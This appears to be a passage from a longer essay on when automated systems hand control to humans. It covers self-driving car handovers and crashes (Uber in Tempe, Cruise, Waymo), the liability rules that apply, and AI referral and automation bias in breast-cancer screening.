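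All this works well when the system gives no decision. United Nations rules require the system to detect every situation in which it must hand over, but a system that has misread the road may not detect that anything is wrong. The driver could override it, but one who is watching a film, as the regulation permits at Level 3, probably won't see the need.

### How quickly drivers respond, and how well they drive

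Most people can take back the wheel within ten seconds. *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (Eriksson and Stanton, 2017) tested 26 people in a motorway simulator at 70 mph, with no emergency and no deadline. Half took back control within 4.6 seconds when they had nothing else to do, and within 6.1 seconds when they had been reading. The slowest times were 26 seconds with nothing else to do and 21 seconds after reading, and by then the car could already have begun to stop, which Regulation 157 allows after ten seconds.

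*Determinants of Take-over Time from Automated Driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies and found that drivers took under three seconds on average to take back control. They responded sooner in urgent situations and later if they were holding a phone or other device.

Drivers who take over quickly don't necessarily drive well. In a simulator study, *Take over!* (2013), Gold, Damböck and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those given five seconds acted sooner but generally drove worse. In another, *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat, Jamson and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steady their steering after the automation switched off. A driver can therefore meet the ten-second deadline and still be driving badly half a minute later.

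Most of this evidence comes from simulators, where people can't be hurt and usually know that a handover is coming. Drivers who have used a system for months without being asked to take over may well respond more slowly. But drivers probably pay closer attention to a real lorry ahead than to a simulated one.

Regulation 157 gives some protection in the half-minute after a handover, when control is weak. The car may keep giving steering help that gradually fades, and its automatic emergency braking must stay on. In Uber's test car, the emergency braking that Volvo had fitted was off whenever the computer was driving.

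### Tempe, 2018: the alert that came too late

On the evening of 18 March 2018 an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. The car was a modified Volvo with a driving system still in development. Uber relied on an operator in the driver's seat to notice the system's errors and intervene.

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, according to Smart Cities Dive, but kept changing its classification of her. *Blind Spot*, a summary by the education company DeepLearning.AI, explains that each change reset the system's record of her movement, so it did not calculate that she was walking into the car's path. The system recognised the emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact and alerted the operator a second later.

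Uber's engineers had found that the system often braked hard for hazards that weren't there, so they added the one-second delay to give it time to check the danger. They had also disabled its emergency steering and braking. The company made the operator responsible for emergencies but did not design the system to alert her to them in time.

The alert came when the car was less than 4 metres from Herzberg, too late for the operator to stop. The car was travelling at 40 mph, or about 18 metres a second. At that speed, a driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard needs roughly 50 metres to stop, so the operator would have had to start reacting about 2.8 seconds before the impact. The system first detected Herzberg when she was about 100 metres away, so warning the operator then of an unidentified object in the road would have left plenty of time to stop. Many such warnings would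 be false, but more false alarms are acceptable in a test car with a paid operator than in a family car.

The street was lit, so an attentive operator would not have needed an alert, but she was looking at her phone. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) named her failure to monitor the road as the probable cause, and Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision of operators as contributing causes. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had gone from two operators in each car to one less than five months before the crash. The unit running the tests had no separate safety division and no formal safety plan. Streetsblog USA reported that Uber acknowledged underestimating how hard the operators' task was.

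After the crash, Uber removed the one-second delay, left Volvo's emergency braking on during automated driving and put a second person back in the car. The company told investigators that the new software would have identified Herzberg and started braking more than four seconds before the impact. By the calculation above, four seconds would have been enough, but Uber got that figure by rerunning a crash it already knew about.

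The NTSB also recommended that the federal road safety regulator require anyone testing such a system on public roads to submit a safety assessment, a request the regulator quoted in its reply (NHTSA (2020)). An outside assessor who asked how Uber knew that its operators were watching the road would have found the weakness without knowing anything about the software.

### Cruise, 2023: pulling over with a person underneath

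On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her in front of a driverless taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over while she was trapped beneath it, and dragged her 20 feet (about 6 metres). She survived, and Fortune (2024) reported that her injuries were severe.

Pulling over is a normal minimum-risk manoeuvre after a minor collision because it clears the lane. Cruise's car pulled over because it had misclassified the collision. Exponent, the engineering firm Cruise hired to find the cause, concluded that the car had tracked the woman accurately before the other car hit her but then classified its own collision with her as a side impact. IoT M2M Council's *Accident report slams Cruise leadership* notes that the car would have made an emergency stop if it had classified the collision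 correctly. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* adds that, according to Exponent, the car had also lost track of the woman's location and misjudged its own position on the road.

The fallback therefore relied on the same faulty model of the car's surroundings as the driving did. The NATS backup similarly ran the same program as the main system, but it stopped, whereas the Cruise car moved. Koopman (2024), an engineer who studies automated vehicle safety, concluded that a standard "minimal risk" response is inadequate in complicated situations and that the car moved too readily after a crash.

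Chow's rule gives a rough measure of how cautious the car should have been. If dragging a person is a thousand times as bad as blocking a lane until help arrives, the car should move only when the chance that someone is under it is below 0.1%. A car that has just hit something and can't account for a pedestrian who was nearby is far less certain than that. Staying put also carries risks, such as a fire or a second collision, but these are rarely too urgent for the car to wait while a person checks the cameras.

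In November 2023 Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its cars so that they would stay still after a similar collision. California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. According to Cruise, the department said this was partly because the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the crash. Fortune reported that Cruise at first told some regulators only that the car had stopped after hitting the woman. Those regulators could not have known from this that the fallback had failed, because a car that hits someone thrown into its path and then stops may have done nothing wrong.

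Cruise's chief executive resigned, and the company dismissed nine other executives and laid off 24% of its staff, according to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024). General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024. Most of what the public knows about the crash comes from two investigations that Cruise paid for. Smith (2024), a law professor, pointed out that the law firm's report covered Cruise's internal discussions at length but none of General Motors', although the firm represented both companies.

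### Waymo, 2025: too many questions at once

A power cut on 20 December 2025 left nearly a third of San Francisco without electricity, according to Autonomous Vehicle International, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's driverless taxis were designed to treat a dark light as a four-way stop, where every vehicle stops and then crosses in turn, and they mostly did so. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

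A Waymo car sometimes sends a request to a remote worker to confirm that it is making the safest choice. During the San Francisco power cut, so many cars sent requests at once that they piled up, much as flight plans had at NATS, and the answers came late. *Waymos froze, blocked traffic during San Francisco power outage* (Mijares Torres, 2025) reported that cars stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing. The power cut also knocked out mobile networks, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025), and a car without a connection may be unable to send a request at all.

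Each referral was reasonable on its own. The mistake was to keep the same threshold when referrals had become more harmful. Suppose a wrong decision at a junction does 1,000 times as much harm as a referral that somebody answers in a few seconds. By Chow's rule, the car should refer the decision whenever its estimated chance of being wrong is above 0.1%. If the answer takes several minutes and the car blocks a junction meanwhile, the referral might do 50 times as much harm as before, and the threshold rises to 5%. A car with an estimated 1% chance of being wrong should then refer the decision on an ordinary day but proceed during a power cut. A fleet can do this only if its cars receive data on the length of the queue.

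The hazard lights signalled the abstention, but the people who saw them could do little about it. Police officers were directing traffic by hand at some junctions, and drivers could see which cars were in the way, but the decision was up to a remote worker with a long queue. Smith, writing for Stanford's Center for Internet and Society, noticed that some of the taxis were blocking one another. Staff who deal with each car separately may not see that one has to move before the others can.

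Waymo eventually had its cars pull over and park, then brought them back to its depots in waves, according to Smart Cities Dive. Pulling over would have been a better default for any car waiting for an answer with a clear kerb nearby. The company then began updating its whole fleet to give the cars more information about regional power cuts. This should help a good deal, since a car with data showing that the whole district has lost power has less reason to treat a dark traffic light as broken or misread. The update doesn't help with other events that could stall hundreds of cars at once, such as a flood or an earthquake. Axios also raised the concern that hundreds of taxis could freeze in a disaster.

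### The UN rules of June 2026

Regulation 157 has no rule for a car like Waymo's, which carries nobody able to take over. In June 2026 the UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the first global regulations for fully automated driving. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that the system must drive at least as well as a competent human, and that the manufacturer must monitor the cars in use and report on their performance.

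Two parallel texts cover automated driving systems: a global technical regulation for countries to bring into their own law, and UN Regulation 185, under which countries recognise one another's approvals. *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company Autocrypt, explains that both divide systems into those that need a "fallback user" in the car and those that don't. A system that needs one must check that this person is ready before handing over. If the user doesn't respond, or there is none, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition".

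Late in the drafting process, a proposal of May 2026, listed in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), replaced "minimal risk manoeuvre" in one table with "fallback to a mitigated risk condition". The new term is more accurate, because the Cruise car's manoeuvre reduced one risk and greatly increased another. According to GlobalAutoRegs, another proposal removed an explanation of how the two types of system would reach that condition differently, because the experts had not fully explored the question.

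Regulation 157 sets times and braking limits that a tester can measure. The new rules depend more on the manufacturer's safety management, its written case that the system is safe, and monitoring after sale, as Japan's representative told the forum in March (GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026)). This suits driverless cars better, since nobody can write a fixed test for every way a car might misread a collision. But it leaves more to the judgement of the people who assess the manufacturer's case. They would need to ask what the car does when it has misread the last five seconds, and what happens when the whole fleet needs help at once.

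### Who is liable before, during and after a handover

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* calls the person who could take control the user-in-charge. While an authorised system is driving, this person commits no offence through the way the car drives. The authorised self-driving entity is responsible for the driving, and CMS's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* says this will usually be the manufacturer or developer. A car that needs no user-in-charge must also have a licensed operator.

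The user's immunity lasts through the transition demand and ends with the transition period, whether or not the user has taken the wheel. The Act also protects people who take over a car that the system has already put in a bad position. They are not guilty of an offence that results from the earlier driving if they then drive as well as could reasonably be expected of a careful and competent driver in the circumstances. Without this protection, a system could hand over just before a crash and make the user the driver at the moment of impact. In deciding whether someone drove well enough after taking over, a court could take into account that drivers need half a minute or more to steady their steering.

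Under Germany's Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2017, a person who switches on a highly automated system legally remains the driver. The driver may look away from the road but must stay alert enough to take over without delay when the system requests it or when it is obvious that the system can no longer work as intended.

| Situation | Britain, once the Act is fully in force | Germany |
|---|---|---|
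| The system is driving normally | The user is immune, and the authorised company is responsible | The user is still the driver in law but may look away |
| The system has demanded a handover | The immunity continues until the transition period ends | The driver must take over without delay |
| The transition period has ended | The user is liable as a driver | There is no separate period of immunity to end |
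| The system is plainly failing but makes no demand | The immunity continues | The driver must take over if the failure is obvious |

The last row matters most for errors. The German rule gives someone a duty to respond to an unsignalled failure, which the British rule does not. But the law has allowed that person to stop watching, and a court that has seen the video several times will judge what was "obvious" differently from someone who was in the car. The British rule is fairer to the user and puts more pressure on the company to make the system detect its own failures. JD Supra's *Robotaxis, ADAS and the regulatory framework for self-driving vehicles in Great Britain* lists exceptions for tampering and for offences unrelated to driving, such as parking offences, but none for inattention before a demand.

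Compensation is decided separately from criminal guilt. In Britain, under a 2018 Act, if a listed car was driving itself, the insurer pays the victim first and can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault. In Germany, the vehicle's keeper is liable without proof of fault, and the keeper's insurer pays. In both countries, an injured person doesn't have to prove what went wrong in the software.

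The British immunity did not take effect when the Act became law in May 2024, and much of the detail is still to come. The Department for Transport held a call for evidence from December 2025 to 5 March 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Developing the automated vehicles regulatory framework*. Allchorne, Folan and McCabe (2026), in *Regulating the future*, count it as the fourth since the previous summer. The department asked, among other things, about a minimum length for the transition period, as Slaughter and May's *Shaping the future of automated vehicles* explains. The government has said it intends to bring the whole Act into force in the second half of 2027.

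The length of the handover period will decide who bears the risk when a user is slow to take over. If the period is 10 seconds, a user who takes 12 is legally the driver for two seconds before touching the wheel. A longer period would protect more users, but the system would have to keep driving safely throughout, which it may not be able to do after a sudden fault.

### The operator in Tempe and the "moral crumple zone"

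A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019) argues in *Moral Crumple Zones* that the human in an automated system can protect the technology in a similar way. When the system fails, people blame the nearest operator, who had little control over what happened, and the system and its makers keep their reputation. Her main examples are the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 and Air France 447.

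The Tempe operator, Rafaela Vasquez, seems to fit. In March 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against Uber. In 2020 a grand jury charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and in July 2023 she pleaded guilty to a lesser charge of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation. Nobody else was prosecuted for the death, although other people had chosen to disable the emergency braking, delay the alert and remove the second operator.

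The case for holding Vasquez responsible is nevertheless strong. Elish's argument is about people with limited control, and Vasquez had a working brake pedal and steering wheel. She only had to look up and brake for a person in the road, whereas the Air France pilots had to diagnose a problem. She was paid to watch the road, and Uber's rules prohibited using a phone while driving. According to the NTSB, the crash came about 19 minutes into her drive, within the half-hour for which Bainbridge thought people could monitor an unchanging display. If operators faced no penalty for ignoring the road, pedestrians near test cars would have less protection.

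Some of these points are weaker than they look. Nineteen minutes is short, but an operator who has spent many shifts in a car that nearly always drives correctly learns that nothing happens when she looks away. Uber could have expected that, and a second operator or a camera that detected when she looked down would have dealt with it. Her defence also said that she was only listening to the television programme on her phone, not watching it. Even so, she could have prevented the death and had a clear duty to do so, which makes a conviction for endangerment reasonable.

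Elish is more persuasive in arguing that the blame stopped with the operator. Vasquez's guilt did not reduce Uber's, since each failure made the other more dangerous. Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash, but criminal law works best against one person who did one thing. Uber's failures were spread over many decisions by people who could each point to the operator as the safeguard.

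When the Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian five years later, there was no operator in the car to blame. The consequences fell on the company and its executives, partly for what they told regulators. The comparison supports Elish's argument, but only loosely, because regulators treated Cruise's conduct after the crash as a separate offence.

Driverless fleets still have people who could end up in Vasquez's position. A remote worker who confirms that a car may cross a dark junction has a few seconds to decide from a camera view, while other cars wait. If the car then hits someone, the company's log will show that a human approved the crossing. The log should also record what was on the screen and how long the worker had to look at it.

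## Reading medical scans: cases the AI refers and cases it gets wrong

A radiologist reading a scan referred by an AI system usually has more time than a remote worker helping a driverless taxi, because the patient has already gone home. The harder problem is discovering the AI's errors. If it misses a cancer, the patient has no reason to challenge the normal result, and nobody may learn of the cancer until it causes symptoms.

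Breast screening is the best-studied example. Healthy women have a mammogram, an X-ray of the breasts, every few years. In many programmes two radiologists read each one, and a consensus meeting settles any disagreements. Nearly all the scans are normal. Sensitivity is the share of cancers a reader flags, and specificity is the share of healthy women the reader clears.

### Settling the confident cases

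*Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening* (Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) proposed a system that classifies the scans it is most confident about and refers the rest. It gives each examination a score from 0 to 1 for signs of cancer and compares that score with two thresholds to decide whether to refer it.

| Score | What happens |
|---|---|
| Below the lower threshold | The AI marks the examination as normal |
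| Between the thresholds | A radiologist reads it without seeing the AI's result |
| Above the upper threshold | A radiologist reads it without seeing the AI's result, and gets a warning only if they pass it as normal |

The researchers used past examinations to set the thresholds so that 97% of the cancers scored above the lower threshold and 98% of the normal examinations scored below the upper one. They then tested the design on records from two German screening sites whose scans the AI had not trained on.

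| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| The AI alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| The AI, with referral to a radiologist | 89.8% | 94.3% |

The AI alone did worse than a radiologist, but the two together did better than either alone, because the AI decided only the cases that were easy for it. It correctly cleared 63% of all examinations. If 10,000 women attended screening and 60 had a cancer that screening can find, one radiologist would find about 52 of the cancers. The radiologist and AI together would find about 54, with about 90 fewer false alarms.

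At one setting of the thresholds, the AI cleared 74% of examinations, but sensitivity fell to 86.8%, slightly below the radiologist's. At another, it cleared 45% and sensitivity rose to 93.3%, but there were more false alarms than with a radiologist alone.

These results come from a simulation that assumed radiologists would accept every normal mark and every warning. The data included only cancers that screening had found, so the study can't show whether the AI would have missed the cancers that both original readers missed. Vara, the company behind the AI, funded the work.

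### Learning when the clinician is more reliable

An AI system's confidence does not by itself show whether it is more reliable than a radiologist. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*, therefore trained a second model, CoDoC, to choose between the AI's reading and the clinician's. CoDoC learns from the diagnostic AI's confidence score, the clinician's opinion and the true answer, usually from a biopsy, for each past case, and never uses the scan itself.

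It uses these to estimate how accurate the AI and the clinicians were at each score, for people with and without the disease. The operator chooses how to weigh missed disease against false alarms, and CoDoC refers a new case if clinicians did better at its score under that weighting. Suppose the operator weights both kinds of error equally. If the AI was right 80% of the time on past scans scoring around 0.4 and clinicians were right 92% of the time, CoDoC would refer a new scan with that score. If the AI was right 99.9% of the time at a score of 0.02 and clinicians 99%, CoDoC would accept the AI's answer.

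Because cancer is rare, the set used to fit the model for British screening had only 243 cancers among its 12,169 cases, and many pairs of thresholds would have fitted them equally well. CoDoC smooths its estimates across neighbouring scores so that a few odd cases don't determine who reads the next scan.

The main test used the records of 25,856 British women. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, report that CoDoC produced 25% fewer false positives than the usual double reading, with no loss of true positives, and left clinicians two thirds fewer cases to read. The earlier preprint gives a specificity of 96.1% for double reading and 96.9% for CoDoC, which implies that false positives fell by closer to a fifth.

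The method depends on the score carrying useful information. CoDoC improved on three of five commercial systems for spotting tuberculosis on chest X-rays. For the other two, Dvijotham and colleagues showed that no way of referring cases by score would have helped significantly. Like the German study, the CoDoC study used past decisions by clinicians who weren't working with the system's referrals. Dvijotham and Cemgil call the research "purely theoretical".

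### The Swedish trial

The strongest evidence from real screening comes from MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial with a more cautious design. Its AI determined how many radiologists read each scan, but at least one radiologist read every scan. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the final results for the nearly 106,000 women who joined between April 2021 and December 2022.

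Half the women had standard double reading. For the others, the AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, one radiologist read examinations scoring 1 to 9 and two read those scoring 10. The AI also marked suspicious areas on the images.

| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
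| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The radiologists' reading workload fell by 44%, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*.

An interval cancer is one that doctors diagnose between a normal screening result and the next scheduled screening. These cancers tend to be aggressive, and the trial's main purpose was to check that AI support did not lead to many more of them. The researchers had decided in advance to tolerate an increase of up to 20%. The rate with AI was 0.88 times the rate without it, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the trial met its target. Lund University announced a 12% fall, from 93 cases to 82, but chance could easily produce a difference of 11, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers.

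The rise in sensitivity also needs careful interpretation. The trial divided the number of cancers found at screening by that number plus the interval cancers, so sensitivity rises whenever screening finds more. With AI, radiologists found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, while interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000, so most of the extra cancers would probably not have come to light before the next round. Finding them early may save lives, but some may have grown so slowly that they would never have done harm. *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* argues that the benefit is real, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. That is reasonable, though results from later screening rounds would be better evidence.

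The trial can't show how much of the gain came from the marks on the images and how much from reserving double reading for high-scoring scans. The triage is clearly weaker on interval cancers. When researchers ran the same version of the AI on past scans from the Norwegian programme, it gave the top score to 87% of the cancers found at screening but only 45% of interval cancers, so more than half the interval cancers would have had a single reader under MASAI's rule. A newer version gave the top score to 94% of the screen-detected cancers but did no better on interval cancers.

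Germany has also used AI in its national programme. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* is weaker evidence than MASAI because radiologists chose when to use the AI-supported viewer. Some chose after seeing that the AI had tagged a scan as normal, so the scans read with the viewer differed from those read without it.

Screening programs can instead keep both radiologists and add the AI as an extra reader. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes an earlier trial, ScreenTrustCAD, in which radiologists did not see the AI's results. A high AI score sent the scan to the consensus meeting even if neither radiologist had flagged it. This design catches human errors without exposing readers to automation bias, but it adds to their work.

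### Following a wrong suggestion

Designs that show radiologists the AI's opinion rely on them to notice when it is wrong. *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), by Thomas Dratsch and colleagues, tested this with 27 radiologists and 50 mammograms. The radiologists rated each mammogram on BI-RADS, a standard scale that runs from normal or benign to suspected cancer. They believed an AI system was suggesting the category, but the researchers had chosen the suggestions.

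The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the system. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, reports the results by the readers' level of experience.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
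| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the most experienced readers were wrong more often than right when the suggestion was wrong. Inexperienced readers were especially likely to follow a suggestion that was too high, which would mean recalling healthy women. The drop in accuracy probably overstates the effect of the bad advice, because the study compares different mammograms rather than the same ones with and without a suggestion. A reading that was off by a single category also counted as wrong.

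A newer Italian experiment includes the missing comparison. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, Filippo Pesapane's team had six breast radiologists read 200 examinations unaided, then with an AI system, and then with the AI plus a heatmap of the areas that had influenced it. The team shifted 30% of the AI's categories by one step without telling the readers. Readers followed the altered suggestion in 36% of cases when they saw it before giving their own reading, and changed their reading to match it in 34% when they saw it afterward.

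With the heatmaps, both rates fell to about 17%. Every reader saw the heatmaps in the last session, so some of the improvement may come from practice with the AI. Half the examinations showed cancer and the AI's error rate was far above that of a real product, so the results don't show how often this happens in a clinic.

Experience gave more protection in a study of brain scans. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked for bulges in blood vessels, and the AI sometimes flagged a harmless feature. Inexperienced readers rated 63% of those scans as unremarkable without the AI and only 23% with it. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable either way. There were only 30 readings per group, but a specialist who can recognise a harmless feature at the flagged spot has a good way to check for that kind of error.

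### Missing what the AI did not flag

A reader can check a false alarm by looking at the place the AI has marked. When the AI misses a cancer, there is no mark to check, so the reader has to search the whole image as carefully as they would without the AI. In July 2026 a team led from the University of Nottingham published a test of how well readers do this. According to AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, ten readers interpreted 60 cases unaided and then, six weeks later, with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas.

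In 14 of the cases the AI had missed a cancer. The median reader found 71% of those cancers unaided but only 39% with the AI. In another 14 cases the AI had marked something harmless, and the share that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% unaided to 39% with the AI. Readers could evidently dismiss many false marks, but they were too ready to assume that no mark meant no cancer.

The team also tracked the readers' eyes and found that, on cancers the AI had missed, readers made slightly fewer fixations per second with the AI than without it (0.44 against 0.47). This fits a less thorough search, though the difference is small. The accounts disagree about shorter fixations, which AuntMinnie links to missed cancers and the team's conference abstract, *Automation bias in action* (2026), links to false alarms. The fall in sensitivity is much firmer evidence than either eye measurement, although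 two thirds of the cases contained cancer, a far higher share than in ordinary screening.

These experiments are consistent with the Swedish MASAI trial. Suppose there are 100 cancers, and the AI flags 80 and misses 20. At the Nottingham rates, readers would find about 14 of those 20 without AI and 8 with it, a loss of six. They would still find more cancers overall with AI if its marks helped them find at least seven more of the other 80. The MASAI results suggest that such gains outweigh the losses. The Radiological Society of North America (RSNA, 2025) reported another eye-tracking study in which AI support made radiologists more accurate and drew their attention to suspicious areas. But AI support helps some women and leads readers to miss cancers in others, and a trial's totals don't show which women were harmed.

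The Nottingham researchers advise makers to reduce missed cancers first, since readers can dismiss false marks. Lowering the threshold would reduce misses but produce more marks, and reading took 34 seconds with four or more marks, compared with 25 seconds with none.

### What to tell the reader of a referred case

When an AI system refers a case, it could give the radiologist its best guess or report only that it was unsure. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) tested this choice outside medicine in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*. They asked 198 members of the public whether photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti showed an animal. An AI system had deferred on all 80 photographs, but the researchers told participants this for only half of them. They chose the set so that the AI's predictions were right half the time.

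| | AI's prediction hidden | AI's prediction shown |
|---|---|---|
| Not told that the AI had deferred | 58.4% correct | about 56% correct |
| Told that the AI had deferred | 61.9% correct | about 59% correct |

The right-hand figures are calculated from the averages in the paper. Participants did best when they were told that the AI had deferred but were not shown its guess. Bondi and colleagues think the notice made people concentrate harder, though they did not measure this.

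The AI's prediction did harm because a wrong one changed more people's answers than a right one. Without help, people already agreed with the AI on 70% of the photographs it had classified correctly but only 45% of those it had got wrong, so a correct prediction had less room to change their answers. Showing the prediction alone raised accuracy by about 5 percentage points when it was right and lowered it by about 9 when it was wrong. People also moved towards the AI more often when they were unsure, as a radiologist with a difficult scan is likely to be.

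Bondi and colleagues doubt that the exact result would hold for other tasks or for experts. Two specialists who took the same test also did better when they knew the AI had deferred, but two people are very little evidence. The argument for hiding the AI's guess still applies, because if a system refers the right cases, its guesses about them are of little use. On the full set of test photographs, the AI was right 98% of the time when it did not defer and 58% when it did. Showing a radiologist such an unreliable prediction risks misleading them for almost no gain.

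The notice should state that the AI has referred the scan and, if possible, why, because the reason affects how the scan should be read. An ambiguous shadow needs a closer look. If the scan is unlike the AI's training examples, perhaps because of an implant or a new machine, it needs an ordinary full reading.

It should also give the share of referred scans that turn out to show cancer, which is lower than a reader might expect. Jeremy Wolfe, a Harvard professor who studies visual search, gave an example in Diagnostic Imaging (2025). If 0.4% of screened women have cancer and the AI clears half the scans, the rate among the rest rises to only 0.8%. A reader who takes a referral to mean that cancer is likely may recall too many women. Overestimating the rate somewhat could be useful, though, since people miss more targets when they expect few.

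Once the reader has recorded an opinion, a confident AI warning can be worth showing, as in the German design. In *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, Pesapane calls reading the scan before opening the AI output the easiest protection against anchoring on its answer. His experiment suggests that this is not enough, because readers gave up correct first opinions about as often as they followed wrong advice they had seen at the start. A better rule would send a disagreement to another radiologist instead of asking the first one to reconsider. The department could still use the recorded opinions to count how often readers gave up a correct answer after seeing the AI output.

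Researchers have not yet settled when to show AI results. RSNA reported that the team that ran its eye-tracking study was testing this and working on ways to predict when the AI is uncertain.

### Should AI clear normal scans alone?

Leibig and colleagues point out that if both radiologists used their system, and it cleared more than half the scans for each, it would save more than one reader's full workload. If the system cleared those scans automatically, as in their simulation, no human would look at them.

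One argument for allowing this is that radiologists are in short supply and spend most of their screening time on normal scans. Their workload will grow because recent guidelines recommend also screening women in their forties and early seventies. Another argument comes from the automation bias experiments. If readers search less carefully once an AI system has found nothing, having a person review those scans may add less safety than it appears to.

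In a study by Milch and colleagues, reported by Imaging Technology News (2025), radiologists reading digital mammograms had a sensitivity of 88.6%. The AI classed about 58% of the examinations as low-risk, and this group contained only 6% of the cancers. Milch and colleagues concluded that AI could free radiologists for harder cases by safely triaging negative scans.

If the AI cleared the low-risk group, the 6% of cancers in that group would be missed, and radiologists, who missed 11.4% of all cancers, would still miss some among the rest. Sensitivity would stay at 88.6% at best, if radiologists would have missed every cancer in the low-risk group anyway, and fall to 82.6% at worst, if they would have found them all. The actual figure depends on how far the AI and the radiologists miss the same cancers, which can't be worked out from their separate accuracy figures.

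Such results are often reported as the share of cleared patients who don't have the disease, which also makes them look safer than they are. In the same study, 99.9% of the women radiologists cleared were free of cancer, compared with 99.8% of those outside the AI's high-risk group. The two figures look almost identical because cancer is rare, but at that threshold the AI missed more than twice as many cancers as the radiologists did.

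The main objection to letting the AI clear scans alone is that nobody would be able to find its errors. With double reading, a second radiologist looks at every scan soon after the first. In the German records, one radiologist found about 87% of the cancers that the pair found together, so the other caught the remaining 13% before the woman got her result. If the AI misses a cancer, the error goes undetected until the woman notices a lump or attends the next round. The next round is two years later in Germany and three in Britain, and a woman at her last invited screening has none.

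A random audit would find few of these errors. In the earlier example of 10,000 women with 60 cancers, a lower threshold that misses 3% of cancers would clear 6,300 scans, about two of them from women with cancer. An auditor would have to read about 3,500 cleared scans to reach one with cancer, and might then miss it. Most of the evidence would have to come from cancer registries years later.

An interval cancer doesn't prove that anyone made an error. In *Missed and true interval cancers on digital breast tomosynthesis screening mammograms*, radiologists reviewed the earlier scans of 46 women who were later diagnosed. They judged 17% to be plain misses and found no sign of cancer on 41%. The AI had correctly identified 35% of the cancers. In another 24%, its score would have kept the scan from being cleared, but it had marked the wrong place, which might have sent the radiologist to healthy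 tissue.

AI-only clearance could still be the better policy if the time it saves lets radiologists find more cancers elsewhere, but no trial described here has tested that. In MASAI, at least one human read every woman's scan. Jessie Gommers, lead author of MASAI's final results, said in a Lancet news release quoted by AJMC (2026) that the results potentially justify using AI to ease radiologists' workloads, which is a narrower claim. A trial of AI-only clearance would need to be about as large as MASAI, whose 106,000 women were only just enough to rule out a 20% rise in interval cancers. It could start with the scans that score very lowest and set in advance the rate of interval cancers at which to stop. The programme would also have to recheck the threshold after every software update, because a new version may give the same scan a different score.

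### Who answers for a cleared scan

Screening rules are still written for human readers. Germany's programme requires two radiologists to read each mammogram independently. US federal rules require each mammography report to name the physician who interpreted the images. The AI used in MASAI has clearance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) and a European CE mark, which allow it to be sold but don't remove a programme's duty to have people read the scans. Pesapane counts more than 1,100 FDA-cleared AI devices in radiology and argues that the difficulty now is how hospitals use them.

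Professional bodies mostly support AI as an aid. The European Cancer Prevention Organization's panel endorses AI-supported reading. In *Developing, Purchasing, Implementing and Monitoring AI Tools in Radiology*, five radiology societies from North America, Europe, Australia and New Zealand warn that automation bias can weaken a reader's oversight.

A radiologist who signs the report is likely to be at least partly liable for a missed cancer. A negligence claim usually depends on whether the doctor did what a competent colleague would have done. If the AI flagged a cancer and the radiologist dismissed it, the patient's lawyer can point to the log as evidence of negligence. Leibig and colleagues say the algorithm can't be held directly accountable when a radiologist rejects its correct warning. Radiologists who fear such claims have a reason to recall every woman the AI flags, which would undo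 much of the benefit of a human check.

If the AI cleared scans alone, there would be no reader to blame for a mistake. Britain's rule for self-driving cars, which makes the authorised company responsible while its system is driving, would be a sensible model. The programme or the manufacturer would be responsible for cleared scans, so whoever set the threshold would bear some of the consequences of setting it badly.

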